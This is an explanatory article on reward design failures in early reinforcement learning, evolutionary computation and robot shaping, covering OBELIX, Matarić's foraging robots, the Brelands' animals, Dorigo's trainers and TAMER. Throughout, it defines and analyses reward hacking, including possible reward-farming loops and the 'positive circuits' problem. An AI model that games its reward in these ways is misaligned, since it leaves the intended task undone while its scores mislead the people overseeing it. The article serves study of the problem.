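# Reward design failures in early robotics, reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, and what AI alignment made of them

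## How rewards and fitness functions were used before AI safety was a field

Reward design is the part of machine learning where a person defines a numerical score for what a learning system should achieve. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation both depend on such a score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more of a number called the reward. In evolutionary computation, a program generates many candidate solutions, scores them and makes new candidates from the best ones. The score stands in for the task the designer wants done, and a high score does not always mean that the task has been done.

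From the early 1980s onward, researchers who applied reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation to robots, simulated creatures, circuits and computer programs repeatedly saw the score rise while the task went undone. The early record of these failures runs from about 1983 to 2015, though the failures themselves did not change at either date. It starts in the year *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) introduced a program that learned to balance a pole. It ends the year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) appeared, as safety was becoming an organized part of machine learning.

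### The reinforcement learning loop

A reinforcement learning program, called an agent, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a single number, called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and it learns by changing this policy.

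The second edition of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018) gives a simple example in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The robot isn't told when to recharge and has to learn a sensible policy by trying actions and seeing which rewards follow.

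What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

One of the chapter's exercises gives rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, with γ set to 0.5. The return is then −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2, while the undiscounted sum is 12. If γ were 0, only the first reward would count. The return would be −1, so an agent would learn to avoid the opening move even though it leads to a reward of 6 two steps later.

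When the discount factor γ is close to 1, a small reward that the agent can collect again and again may be worth more than a large one that ends the run. For example, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, while a single reward of 50 that ends the run has a return of at most 50.

Many methods in this field work by estimating the return that will follow from each action in each state, and then choosing the action with the highest estimate. One of them is Q-learning, which Smart and Kaelbling, in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (2002), used on a wheeled robot. In its basic form it keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and corrects one entry after every step:

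Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action just tried in it, r is the resulting reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Because each entry depends on the entries for the next state, the effect of a reward spreads backward over repeated runs to the actions that led to it.

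### The evolutionary loop

Evolution can happen in a computer as well as in nature, and the ingredients are the same: replication, variation and selection. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain how a program supplies them. It copies a data structure that serves as a candidate's genome, makes random changes to the copy, and then decides which candidates get to reproduce. In engineering work the decision usually rests on a fitness function, a score that the researcher writes. For a legged robot the obvious choice is the distance that it walks before it falls. The algorithm breeds from the controllers that went farthest, tests their offspring, and repeats. (Some experiments have no explicit fitness function. Their digital organisms compete for processor time or memory, and the ones that manage to copy themselves persist.)

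An evolutionary algorithm of this kind learns less from each trial than a method that estimates returns. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with tic-tac-toe in the first edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). An evolutionary method holds a player fixed, lets it play many games, and uses only the results. If the player wins, all of its behavior gets credit, including moves that never came up. A method that estimates returns can also use what happened during the game. This difference affects learning speed, but it doesn't protect either method from a badly chosen score.

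### Three research fields and their machines

Behavior-based robotics developed in the second half of the 1980s, largely around Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that artificial intelligence had spent thirty years manipulating symbols with too little connection to the physical world. His group built robots from layers of simple behaviors that ran side by side, each connecting sensors to motors, with no central plan. The first robot, Allen, avoided obstacles, wandered at random and headed for distant places, but its layers ran on a separate computer off the robot. Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. Herbert carried 24 slow 8-bit processors, and the links between them passed at most ten 24-bit packets a second. The group programmed these behaviors by hand.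 A researcher who wanted such a robot to learn its behaviors would have to compute a reward from the same few crude sensors.

Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea of reinforcement learning to a 1948 proposal by Alan Turing and to 1954, when Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated it on a digital computer and Marvin Minsky described an analog version. Most researchers then moved on to learning from labeled examples. Sutton and Barto returned to the subject in late 1979 to find a computational account of how a system can learn by trial and error to get something from its environment. Their test problem was balancing a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. The program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and its only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of the track.

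This work was small in scale. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), simulated the cart on a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, and divided its possible situations into 162 regions. The program typically failed about 70 times before it kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes of simulated time. Jervis and Fallside, in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (1992), believed their controller was the first of its kind to learn on a real pendulum in real time, nine years after the simulated version of 1983.

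Researchers used evolutionary computation to study evolution under controlled conditions and to find designs that people could not easily work out by hand, often using the same software for both. John Holland published a general theory of adaptation by selection in 1975, and in the 1990s researchers were evolving robot controllers, virtual creatures and electronic circuits. Testing took the most time, since every candidate in every generation needs a score. Testing 100 candidates per generation on a robot for one minute each, over 100 generations, takes 10,000 minutes, or almost a week of continuous running. A simulator can be much faster, but any error in its physics then becomes part of what the fitness function measures.

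### Rare rewards and the credit assignment problem

The simplest reward for a robot is one number for success and perhaps another for a collision, with zero everywhere else. Smart and Kaelbling call such a reward function sparse and note that it is usually easy to write because it corresponds to physical events. But an untrained robot acts more or less at random and may never reach those events. If it doesn't, a Q-learning table that starts with zeros stays at zero, because every update combines a zero reward with zero estimates.

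Smart and Kaelbling measured how rarely a robot would reach its goal by chance. They simulated a robot that moved forward at a constant speed and steered at random, starting three meters from the goal and facing it, with no obstacles in the way. Only 18.7% of the runs reached the goal within a week of simulated time, and those took 6.54 hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery lasted. Even from one meter away, fewer than half of the runs succeeded. A better exploration method would have done better, but a standard learning program of the time had little besides random exploration to rely on.

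By the time an agent reaches a reward, it has taken hundreds of actions, of which some helped, some did harm and most made no difference. The agent has to distribute credit for the success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it, which Minsky named the credit assignment problem in 1961. In pole balancing, the program has to assign blame for a failure, and the pole usually falls long after the mistake that caused the fall. Barto, Sutton and Anderson's program learned an internal evaluation that marked some situations as close to failure, so that it could avoid those situations as well as failure itself.

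A more direct remedy was to make the reward less rare. This is one form of shaping, which means speeding up learning by adding rewards for partial progress or by training on easier stages first. As an example of a dense reward, one that is nonzero at most steps, Smart and Kaelbling suggest the sum of the distances to the obstacles divided by the distance to the goal. This gives the robot useful feedback after every move, but if arriving ends the run, a robot that lingers just short of the goal can keep collecting large rewards that it would give up by arriving. Smart and Kaelbling instead kept the sparse reward and had a person drive the robot with a joystick at first, so that the learning program had some successes to learn from. The whole training took about two hours.

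Training in stages can also reduce failures during learning without changing the reward. Selfridge and colleagues found that their program failed more than 250 times before it learned to balance the pole on a two-meter track. When they started it on a 4.8-meter track and shortened the track in steps, it failed 82 times in total.

The same paper has an early example of the effects of adding a term to the reward. Selfridge and colleagues wanted the program to balance the pole without holding it within one degree of vertical, so they penalized each step in that region a tenth as much as a failure. The share of time the pole spent there fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty lowered it further but made crashing relatively more attractive, and the program failed more often. This is partly because, ignoring discounting, ten steps in the region carried the same total penalty as one crash at the original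 setting, and doubling the penalty would reduce that to five steps.

### What the reward should specify

In their 1998 textbook, and again in its 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto advised designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning but not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the center of the board. If captures earn rewards, the program might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game as a result. Sutton and Barto would instead put the designer's knowledge of how to win into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of the return.

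Following the rule against rewarding subgoals can make learning harder. If a chess program gets its first nonzero reward at the end of the game, it has the same sparse reward and credit assignment problems that led people to reward captures in the first place. Much of the early record describes designers who broke the rule for this reason. Later researchers found a safe way to do some of what these designers wanted. In their method, potential-based shaping, the added reward is the change in a number assigned to each state.

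The line between "what" and "how" is also not always easy to draw. The textbook suggests a small penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm that moves objects. Smoothness may be part of the task, or it may be the designer's opinion about good technique, and only the designer can say which. A reward that sticks to the goal can also leave out something important. In one of the book's exercises, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting, and it never gets better at escaping because a slow escape earns the same return as a fast one.

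### Reward hacking, failure to learn and surprising solutions

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward or fitness function without doing the intended task. The term is newer than most of the early cases, and it does not imply that the system intended anything. A learning algorithm does the same computation whether or not it raises the score in the way its designers wanted.

Sutton and Barto's example of a chess player shows what the definition leaves out. If captures earn rewards, a program that takes few pieces and loses has failed to learn, and more training or a better algorithm may help. A program that takes many pieces and still loses is reward hacking, and more training is likely to make the problem worse. A program that wins with moves its designer never considered has done what the designer wanted. To tell these outcomes apart, someone has to check performance on the task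 separately from the score.

Lehman and colleagues draw similar distinctions in their collection of 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. They separate cases where the fitness function rewarded the wrong thing from cases where the result went beyond what the experimenter thought possible. In another group, evolution exploited a bug in the software or hardware. These cases also count as reward hacking when the bug raises the score but the task remains undone, even if the formula for the score was sound.

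Their collection also explains why the early record is incomplete. Researchers tended to treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and go on with the experiment, and the stories spread by word of mouth at conferences and in research groups. The published cases are good evidence of how these failures happen, but not of how common they were.

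## Box-pushing and foraging robots: many small rewards in place of one

In 1991 the IBM researchers Mahadevan and Connell tried to get a behavior-based robot to learn the kind of behaviors that Brooks's group had written by hand. Their robot, OBELIX, had to find empty cartons in a cluttered laboratory and push them. Their first attempt used a single reward for pushing and did badly, so they split the task into three behaviors and gave each its own reward function. Maja Matarić, a doctoral student of Brooks, took the idea further with a group of robots that collected pucks. In both projects the designers replaced one rare reward with several frequent ones, and most of the new rewards depended on sensor readings that only roughly matched what the designers wanted.

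### OBELIX and its three reward functions

OBELIX had a three-wheeled base 12 inches across and a radio link to a workstation that did the computing. Each of its eight sonar units, four facing forward and two on each side, supplied two bits. The NEAR bit came on for an echo from 9 to 18 inches away, and the FAR bit for one from 18 to 30 inches away. An infrared detector on the front turned on the BUMP bit when something was about 4 inches ahead. The last bit, STUCK, came on when the motors drew too much current while driving forward, as happens when a robot pushes something that won't move. The 18 bits could describe 262,144 states. In each state, the robot had five actions: drive forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

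Mahadevan and Connell decided in advance when each behavior would take control. Following Brooks's "subsumption architecture", they gave getting unstuck priority over pushing, and pushing priority over finding. Pushing stayed active for five steps after the robot lost contact with a box, to give the robot a chance to recover it. Within each behavior, the robot used Q-learning to learn which action to take from that behavior's reward alone.

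| Behavior | Positive reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Find a box | +3 for driving forward and getting a NEAR echo in front | −1 if there is no such echo |
| Push it | +1 for driving forward with BUMP still on | −3 for losing contact |
| Get unstuck | +1 for moving forward again | −3 for staying stuck |

A training run lasted 2,000 steps, so the robot could visit fewer than 1% of the possible states. Mahadevan and Connell therefore had it apply what it learned in one state to similar states. One version of the program measured similarity by counting the bits that differed, with extra weight on BUMP and STUCK. The other sorted states into statistical clusters.

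With clustering, the finding behavior had an average reward of 0.16 per step at the end of its run, on a scale from −1 to 3. It scored well above a program that acted at random but below one the researchers had written by hand. Across the three behaviors, the learned versions came close to or beat the hand-written program.

The random program did much worse overall but was good at getting unstuck. Mahadevan and Connell explain that a robot thrashing around at random soon frees itself from an obstacle. Four of its five actions are turns, so before long it faces open floor, and the next forward move earns the reward. They also noticed that OBELIX easily learned to turn when stuck, but not in the right direction or by the right amount. Any turn that freed the robot led to the same +1, and a poor turn led to less reward only if it left the robot stuck for longer. A high score on this behavior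 is therefore weak evidence that the robot learned much.

### One reward against three

In the first, unsuccessful version, a single module controlled the robot throughout. It received a reward of 1 when the robot drove forward, BUMP was on in two successive states, and STUCK was off in the second. It received 0 on every other step. Mahadevan and Connell compared the two designs by counting the steps each spent pushing a box in a run of 2,000. With clustering, the single module pushed for 35 steps and the three modules for 72. With the bit-counting method, the figures were 27 and 65.

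The three modules did at least twice as well, although 72 steps is still only 3.6% of the run. Mahadevan and Connell attribute the low numbers partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes by sonar. They counted almost exactly what the single module was rewarded for, so its poor result was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking.

The comparison can't show why the three modules did better, because several things changed together. The modular design made rewards more frequent and added penalties. It also divided the task into parts, set rules for when each part applied, and gave the robot a short memory in the form of the five extra steps. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* (Mahadevan and Connell, 1991) lists infrequent rewards and the difficulty of encoding past states as separate obstacles, and the modules addressed both at once. The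 journal version, *Automatic programming of behavior-based robots using reinforcement learning* (1992), adds simulator data and credits the faster learning to dividing the task into simpler subtasks.

Two further tests would have helped to separate these causes, one giving a single module all three sets of rewards and the other giving three modules only the original reward for pushing. The robot comparison has only one count for each combination of design and learning method, with no measure of how much the count varied from run to run.

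John Koza and James Rice raised a different objection in 1992, arguing that reinforcement learning had needed considerable human knowledge and intervention. They had applied genetic programming, a form of evolutionary computation that breeds computer programs, to the similar task of moving a box from the middle of an irregular room to the wall, and compared their result with published reinforcement learning results. The objection fits OBELIX, whose designers chose the behaviors, their order of priority and the conditions for using them, as well as the rewards. Genetic programming needed less of this, but a person still had to write its fitness function.

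### What a robot could earn from a wall

OBELIX could have exploited its rewards as Mahadevan and Connell defined them, though they don't report that it did. They used the NEAR bits of the central front sonars as a "matched filter" for boxes, but a wall at the same distance would switch on the same bits.

Suppose one forward move brings a wall into NEAR range and turning earns nothing. The robot drives toward the wall for +3, turns around in four steps, drives away for −1, and turns around again in four steps. These ten steps earn +2, or 0.2 per step, even with no box in the room. That is slightly more than the 0.16 that the finding behavior averaged, although the 0.16 includes early mistakes and the one action in ten that the program chose at random.

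The pushing reward was harder to earn from a wall than from a box. BUMP would come on, but the motors would strain, STUCK would come on too, and the behavior for getting unstuck would take over. The robot thus told a box from a wall mainly by one measurement of motor current. The behavior for getting unstuck could then earn +1 for leaving the wall, and its reward function included no penalty for having driven into it.

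With separate rewards, the finding behavior earned nothing for pushing, so it could not learn that boxes led to pushing and walls did not. A single module could in principle have learned this, because only a movable object would produce its reward, but in practice it received too few rewards to learn much. Dividing the reward made learning easier partly by letting each behavior ignore what happened next, so the designers had to make sure that success in one behavior prepared the robot for the next.

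### Matarić's foraging robots

In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) trained up to four wheeled robots to find pucks and carry them to a home region. Each robot had a gripper, contact sensors, infrared sensors and a radio, and worked out its position from two fixed beacons. The robots started with four built-in behaviors: wandering safely, moving away from other robots, going home and resting. Grasping, dropping and avoiding obstacles were reflexes, so a robot closed its gripper on any puck between its fingers and released it on reaching home.

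The robots had to learn when to use each of the four behaviors. Matarić described a robot's situation by four yes-or-no conditions: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was "night", a rest period set by an internal clock. This gave 16 situations and a table of 64 values to learn, far fewer than OBELIX had.

Even with so small a table, the robots learned little from a single reward for bringing a puck home, partly because they got in each other's way. The result of choosing a behavior depended on what the other robots were doing, but the four conditions recorded nothing about them except whether one was near. A learning program that passes credit back from a delivery to earlier choices needs those choices to have fairly consistent results, and here they often didn't.

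Chance successes added to the problem. In Matarić's example, a robot carrying a puck swerves to avoid something and happens to enter the home region. The reward then strengthens avoidance, which is not generally a good way to get home. Matarić calls this a fortuitous reward. Such accidents might average out over thousands of simulated runs, but Matarić's trials lasted 15 minutes each.

Matarić first set rewards for several events. A robot received a positive reward for grasping a puck, dropping one at home or waking up at home, and a negative reward for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. Matarić then added two progress estimators, which gave rewards while a behavior was still running. The first was active whenever a robot held a puck, and gave a positive reward if the robot got closer to home, a negative one if it moved farther away, and nothing if the distance stayed the same. The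 second was active when another robot was near, and gave a positive reward if the distance between the two robots grew and a negative one otherwise. Like OBELIX, the robots got all these rewards from their own sensors and clocks, whereas in some other projects of the period a human or programmed trainer supplied them.

Matarić's system also used the estimators to decide when to end a behavior. A robot wandering with a puck may eventually reach home, so a program that relies only on the reward has no clear basis for ending the behavior. When measured progress fell below a threshold, the control program switched to a behavior the robot had not yet tried in that situation or, if it had tried them all, to the one with the highest total reward so far.

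Matarić compared three sets of rewards, with 20 trials for each. The score was the share of situations in which a robot's learned choice matched that of a policy she had worked out by hand.

| Rewards | Learning method | Share of the hand-made policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing a puck home | Q-learning | At most one third |
| Five events | Adding up rewards | At least half, and about 60% on average |
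| Five events and two progress estimators | Adding up rewards | At least two thirds |

The details fit Matarić's explanation. With the estimators, robots quickly learned what to do while carrying a puck, even though radio delays often made their position estimates wrong. They took longer to learn how to look for pucks, where no estimator measured their progress.

The first two rows of the table differ in the learning method as well as the rewards, so the gain between them could have come from either. The last two rows share a method, but the estimators added both extra rewards and a rule for ending behaviors. A version that stopped unproductive behaviors without rewarding progress would have shown how much the stopping rule helped by itself. How closely a robot matched the hand-made policy is also an indirect measure of how well it foraged. Matarić notes that some mismatches did no harm,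 because a robot without a puck could get away from another robot just as well by going home or wandering as by using the behavior designed for that purpose.

### Could a robot farm the progress rewards?

The closest thing to reward hacking in these experiments came from the robots that had event rewards but no progress estimators. They kept wandering and grasping and neglected to go home. Grasping a puck earned an immediate reward, while the reward for delivering it came later and less reliably. Matarić attributes the problem to delayed rewards and the lack of any way to end unproductive behavior.

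The progress rewards could also be exploited, though Matarić doesn't report that any robot did so. Suppose the homing estimator gives +1 for each step toward home and −1 for each step away. A robot that approaches in ten short steps and retreats in two long ones earns +8 and ends up where it started. Matarić tested both simple rewards of this kind and rewards with graded values. If a graded reward is proportional to the change in distance, the gains and losses of a round trip cancel out, an idea that potential-based shaping later made exact. The estimator for nearby robots was inactive until another robot came near, so a robot could approach another without a penalty, earn a reward for moving away, and approach again.

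Matarić's learning method made such loops hard to learn. It added up the rewards that each behavior received in each situation and did not count rewards that came afterward. A robot that moved away from home with a puck got a penalty, and no credit for the chance to approach again. Q-learning does pass such credit back, which is partly why a simulated bicycle later learned to ride in circles. Loops were also harder to learn because Matarić's robots chose among four complete behaviors and could not build their own paths from small movements.

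The event rewards allowed a simpler loop. A robot that had just dropped a puck at home could wander around the home region, pick up a puck already there and drop it again, earning two rewards each time. Matarić's earlier hand-written program for the same task had robots ignore pucks in the home region. The description of the learning robots doesn't mention this exception, so the loop may have been open to them. Counting the pucks brought in from outside would have revealed the loop, but comparison with the hand-made policy would not, because wandering was the correct choice for a robot at home without a puck.

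In a later experiment, Matarić (1997) had two six-legged robots push a box too large for either to move to the goal alone. Each robot had two whiskers to feel the box and five sensors to find a bright light at the goal. The reward depended on the robots' direction and distance from the light, not on the box's position, so a robot could have earned it by leaving the box and walking toward the light. Matarić judged the result by whether both robots learned the intended policy. They did in over 85% of the trials, after 7.3 minutes on average.

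### Rewards for one robot and rewards for the team

With several robots, a designer also has to decide who receives each reward. In the same paper Matarić describes four foraging robots that were supposed to give way to each other and to announce where they had found pucks. A robot that receives only its own rewards gains little from either behavior, because giving way delays its own delivery and an announcement helps only the others. Matarić had robots that were close together share their rewards by radio, so that a robot that gave way also benefited when the other one delivered its puck. In over 90% of the trials all four robots learned both behaviors, typically within 20 to 25 minutes. This time Matarić also measured how long the group took to collect a fixed number of pucks, and the time improved.

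*Learning Roles* (Balch, 1997) compared individual and team rewards in simulated soccer. Teams of four used Q-learning to learn when to go to the ball, get behind it or drop back, and played against a fixed team that Balch had programmed by hand. Under the team reward, every player received +1 when its team scored and −1 when the other team did. Under the individual reward, only the player closest to the ball received the +1 or −1.

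The teams with a shared reward won by an average of 6 goals to 4. Their players took on different roles, always including at least one attacker and one goalkeeper. The teams with individual rewards lost by 4 to 6, and in all ten, every player became an attacker. Balch explains that a goalkeeper would often be closest to the ball when the other team scored, and never when its own team did. Both schemes rewarded the same goals, and the four individual rewards always added up to the team's goal difference, so the individual scheme failed because of how it divided the points among the players.

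Foraging gave the opposite result. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch simulated groups of up to eight robots that sorted red and blue objects into separate bins. Robots rewarded for their own deliveries collected more than robots rewarded for anyone's delivery. Balch tentatively suggests that this is because soccer needs a team, while a robot can forage alone. A team reward also makes a forager's own contribution hard to distinguish. In a group of eight equally productive robots, seven out of eight rewards each robot received would be for other robots' deliveries.

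Balch's foraging experiment also tested a version of Matarić's rewards for partial progress. Unlike the OBELIX comparison, it changed only the rewards and kept the same six behaviors and learning method throughout. Robots given progress rewards learned fastest, but in the end they collected about as much as robots rewarded only for their own deliveries.

The robots showed no sign of farming the progress rewards, although Q-learning could have found a loop that exploited them. A change Balch made to speed up learning may have helped prevent this. Each step without a pickup or delivery earned a negative event reward, where Matarić's robots had received zero, so moving back and forth was penalized. Balch generally preferred to reward only deliveries, because this was less specific to one task and relied less on the programmer's opinions. He recommended progress rewards mainly when a robot has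 to learn quickly.

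## Robots rewarded by a trainer

OBELIX and Matarić's foraging robots computed their rewards from their own sensors. Other researchers used a trainer outside the learning program to judge the robot's moves as it made them. They borrowed both this method and the word "shaping" from animal training. In the robot projects of the 1990s, the trainer was often a second computer program, and in the 2000s researchers began to study ordinary people as trainers. The trainer's oversights and habits become part of the reward.

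### Animals that drifted away from the rewarded act

The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained laboratory animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations of a behavior. To teach a pigeon to turn in a circle, a trainer gives it food for a slight turn, then only for a quarter turn, and so on until it completes the circle. The condition for a reward gets stricter as the animal improves, whereas OBELIX's reward functions stayed the same throughout training.

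Keller and Marian Breland built a business on this method. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reviews their 14 years of training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, store displays and television commercials. Much of the work went well, but some animals learned an act, performed it reliably and then drifted into other behavior, even though only the act brought them food.

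In one exhibit a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and got food after every four or five coins. The pigs were quick at first, but over weeks or months they slowed down because they kept dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help. A raccoon had learned to put one coin in a box, but when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together. About 20% of the chickens that had to peck a toy capsule off a slide dragged capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor.

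Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash theirs, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. Breland and Breland named the phenomenon "instinctive drift". Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compared it to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal of food much as it responds to food. The coins and capsules regularly came before a meal, so the animals began to treat them as something to eat.

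None of this was reward hacking, because the animals got less food as a result. A pig that maximized its food would have dropped the coins straight into the bank. Another of the Brelands' exhibits came closer to reward hacking. They wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, and more than half of the chickens scratched at the platform while they waited. The food depended only on standing there, so scratching did not reduce it, and a chicken might make 10,000 needless scratches in a three-hour working day. The Brelands changed the exhibit to suit the behavior and presented it as a dancing chicken.

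The robot trainers of the 1990s borrowed the method and had less reason to worry about the drift, because a Q-learning table that starts with zeros has no instincts. Some researchers did build instincts in. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a robot that started with "innate" sequences of actions, which the trainer then edited into several different tasks by giving rewards. In the capsule exhibit, the chickens first learned to peck at capsules that lay still, and the pounding almost always began only after the capsules started to roll toward the birds. Training a machine in stages can fail in the same way whenever the easy stage lacks something that changes the machine's behavior in the hard one.

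### A computer program as the trainer

Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti brought shaping to robots with colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano. In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) connected simulated and real robots to Alecsys, a learning program made up of many if-then rules. Each rule links a condition on the robot's sensors to an action and has a strength. When several rules lead to different actions, the robot usually follows the strongest. A reward or punishment changes the strength of the rules that produced the latest action, and an evolutionary algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones.

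A separate reinforcement program supplied a steady stream of these rewards and punishments. The robots were small and wheeled, controlled by desktop computers over a cable or modem. Shalizi, in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a 1999 review of Dorigo and Colombetti's book on the project, lists the robots' sensors as bumpers, sonar and light detectors that typically averaged the brightness over half of the surroundings. The robots learned to follow a light, to search for one behind an obstacle, to gather "food" and bring it home, and to run for shelter at a loud noise. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, showed that one of them could learn to approach a light despite sensor noise and deliberate damage. The group later trained an industrial robot arm in the same way.

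For complex tasks, Dorigo and Colombetti trained each part separately. One robot had to chase a light but flee from noise. It learned one set of rules for chasing, which ignored the noise, and another for fleeing, which ignored the light. They then froze both sets and trained a third to choose between them. Mahadevan and Connell had divided OBELIX's task similarly but set the priorities of its behaviors by hand. Learning the priorities required another reward function. Shalizi notes that this was often the hardest to write, because the program had to reward momentary choices in a way that added up to the right overall behavior.

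Dorigo and Colombetti also had to choose whether to reward the result of a move or its apparent intention, meaning the move that the robot's rules had selected. Imperfect hardware can make the two differ. For example, the rules may select a left turn toward the light, but a wheel slips and the robot turns right. A program that measures distance to the light then punishes a sensible choice, although if the wheel always slips, those punishments eventually teach the robot to compensate. A program that judges the selected move gives more consistent feedback, but it would keep rewarding a robot with a faulty wheel as it drove away from the light. It also relies on the designer's opinion of how to reach the light, which is the kind of reward that Sutton and Barto advised against.

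### When the trainer and the robot have different information

A trainer that judges correctly can also teach badly if its judgments depend on something the robot can't detect. Suppose a robot has one light detector on its left side and one on its right. If the reinforcement program has the light's exact position, it might reward a small turn when the light is slightly to the left and a large turn when it is far to the left. The two situations can look identical to the robot, so it is rewarded and punished for the same action in what appears to be the same state, and more training won't resolve the conflict.

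A trainer can also lack information that the robot has. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) trained simulated robots to perform sequences of actions in which the right move depends on the robot's internal state, a simple kind of memory, as well as on its sensors. For example, a robot that has to visit two places in turn needs to remember which comes next. A trainer who sees it head for one of them may be unable to tell whether it is following the sequence or has forgotten which place comes next. Colombetti and Dorigo call such situations ambiguous and tried two remedies. In one, the robot signaled to the trainer. In the other, it learned to coordinate its behavior in a simpler setting, where the trainer could always judge the move, and then transferred what it had learned to the harder setting.

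They also gave the robot a "reinforcement sensor", an input that recorded whether the last signal had been a reward or a punishment. With this input the robot developed rules for recovering from its mistakes. An ordinary learning agent uses a reward to change its future choices but doesn't treat it as part of the current situation, so it can't respond directly to having just made a mistake.

The designers of a learning algorithm also have to make assumptions about what a punishment means. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later project by Urzelai and Floreano with Dorigo and Colombetti, used an algorithm that turns sensor readings into a string of zeros and ones for the motors. After a reward, it makes the same string more likely. After a punishment, it makes the opposite string more likely, as if the opposite of a wrong action were the right one. If each wheel has one bit that sets it to forward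 or backward, a robot that the program punishes for driving straight at a wall learns to reverse, even if a turn would have been better.

In the same paper, Urzelai and colleagues write that when a trained robot fails to do its task, either it has not learned what it was taught, or it has learned correctly but "has not been taught the right thing". This is close to the distinction between a failure to learn and reward hacking. They asked engineers to assess the learning process and the reinforcement program separately. The automatic check in their own robot's modules could cover only the learning process. A module resumed learning when its performance fell below a threshold, such as 90% positive signals. The reinforcement program supplied those signals, so a robot that had learned the wrong task well would pass.

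### How people reward a learning agent

Writing a reinforcement program takes an engineer, but anyone who can tell good behavior from bad could in principle train a robot by rewarding it directly. In a study reported in 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people with no training in the method to teach a simulated robot a new task by giving it rewards, which the robot learned from by reinforcement learning. The participants' teaching differed in three ways from what such an algorithm is designed for.

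The participants gave more praise than punishment. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people may have used the reward to motivate the robot as well as to inform it. Participants also used rewards to guide what the robot would do next. Someone who wants a robot to pick up a spoon may encourage it with praise when it is facing the spoon, but the algorithm credits the praise to whatever the robot did just before. Participants also changed how they gave rewards as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state gets the same reward on average, but a person may praise an action at first and take it for granted an hour later.

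W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, designed a learning method called TAMER around human trainers. A person watches the agent and gives positive or negative signals, and the program learns to predict which signal the person would give for each action in each state. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up the rewards that might follow later. The reason, according to *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, is that a person can foresee where a behavior will lead and respond right away, so the signal is already a judgment of the recent action. The paper also considers feedback on actions the robot intends to take, which would give people a proper way to provide the guidance that Thomaz and Breazeal had observed.

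In 2009 Knox and Stone compared TAMER with other methods on Tetris.

| Method | Average lines cleared at game 3 | Average at its peak | Games played to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, with a human trainer | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (2004) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration (1996) | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm (2004) | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning (2006) | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

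TAMER learned to play passably in three rounds, when most of the other methods were still placing blocks at random. But two of the methods that learned from the game's own score, the genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method, eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. The comparison is rough because the other figures come from separate projects over ten years, but the gap is far too large for small differences in setup to explain.

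### How praise can teach an agent never to finish

TAMER ignores later rewards, although ordinary reinforcement learning gets much of its power from looking ahead. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested how looking ahead affects agents that learn from human rewards. They varied the discount factor γ in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, and found that agents needed a low discount factor to perform well. They attribute this to what they call the "positive circuits" problem. If people mostly give positive rewards, an agent that looks far ahead can collect more by going around in a circle than by reaching the goal, which ends the rewards.

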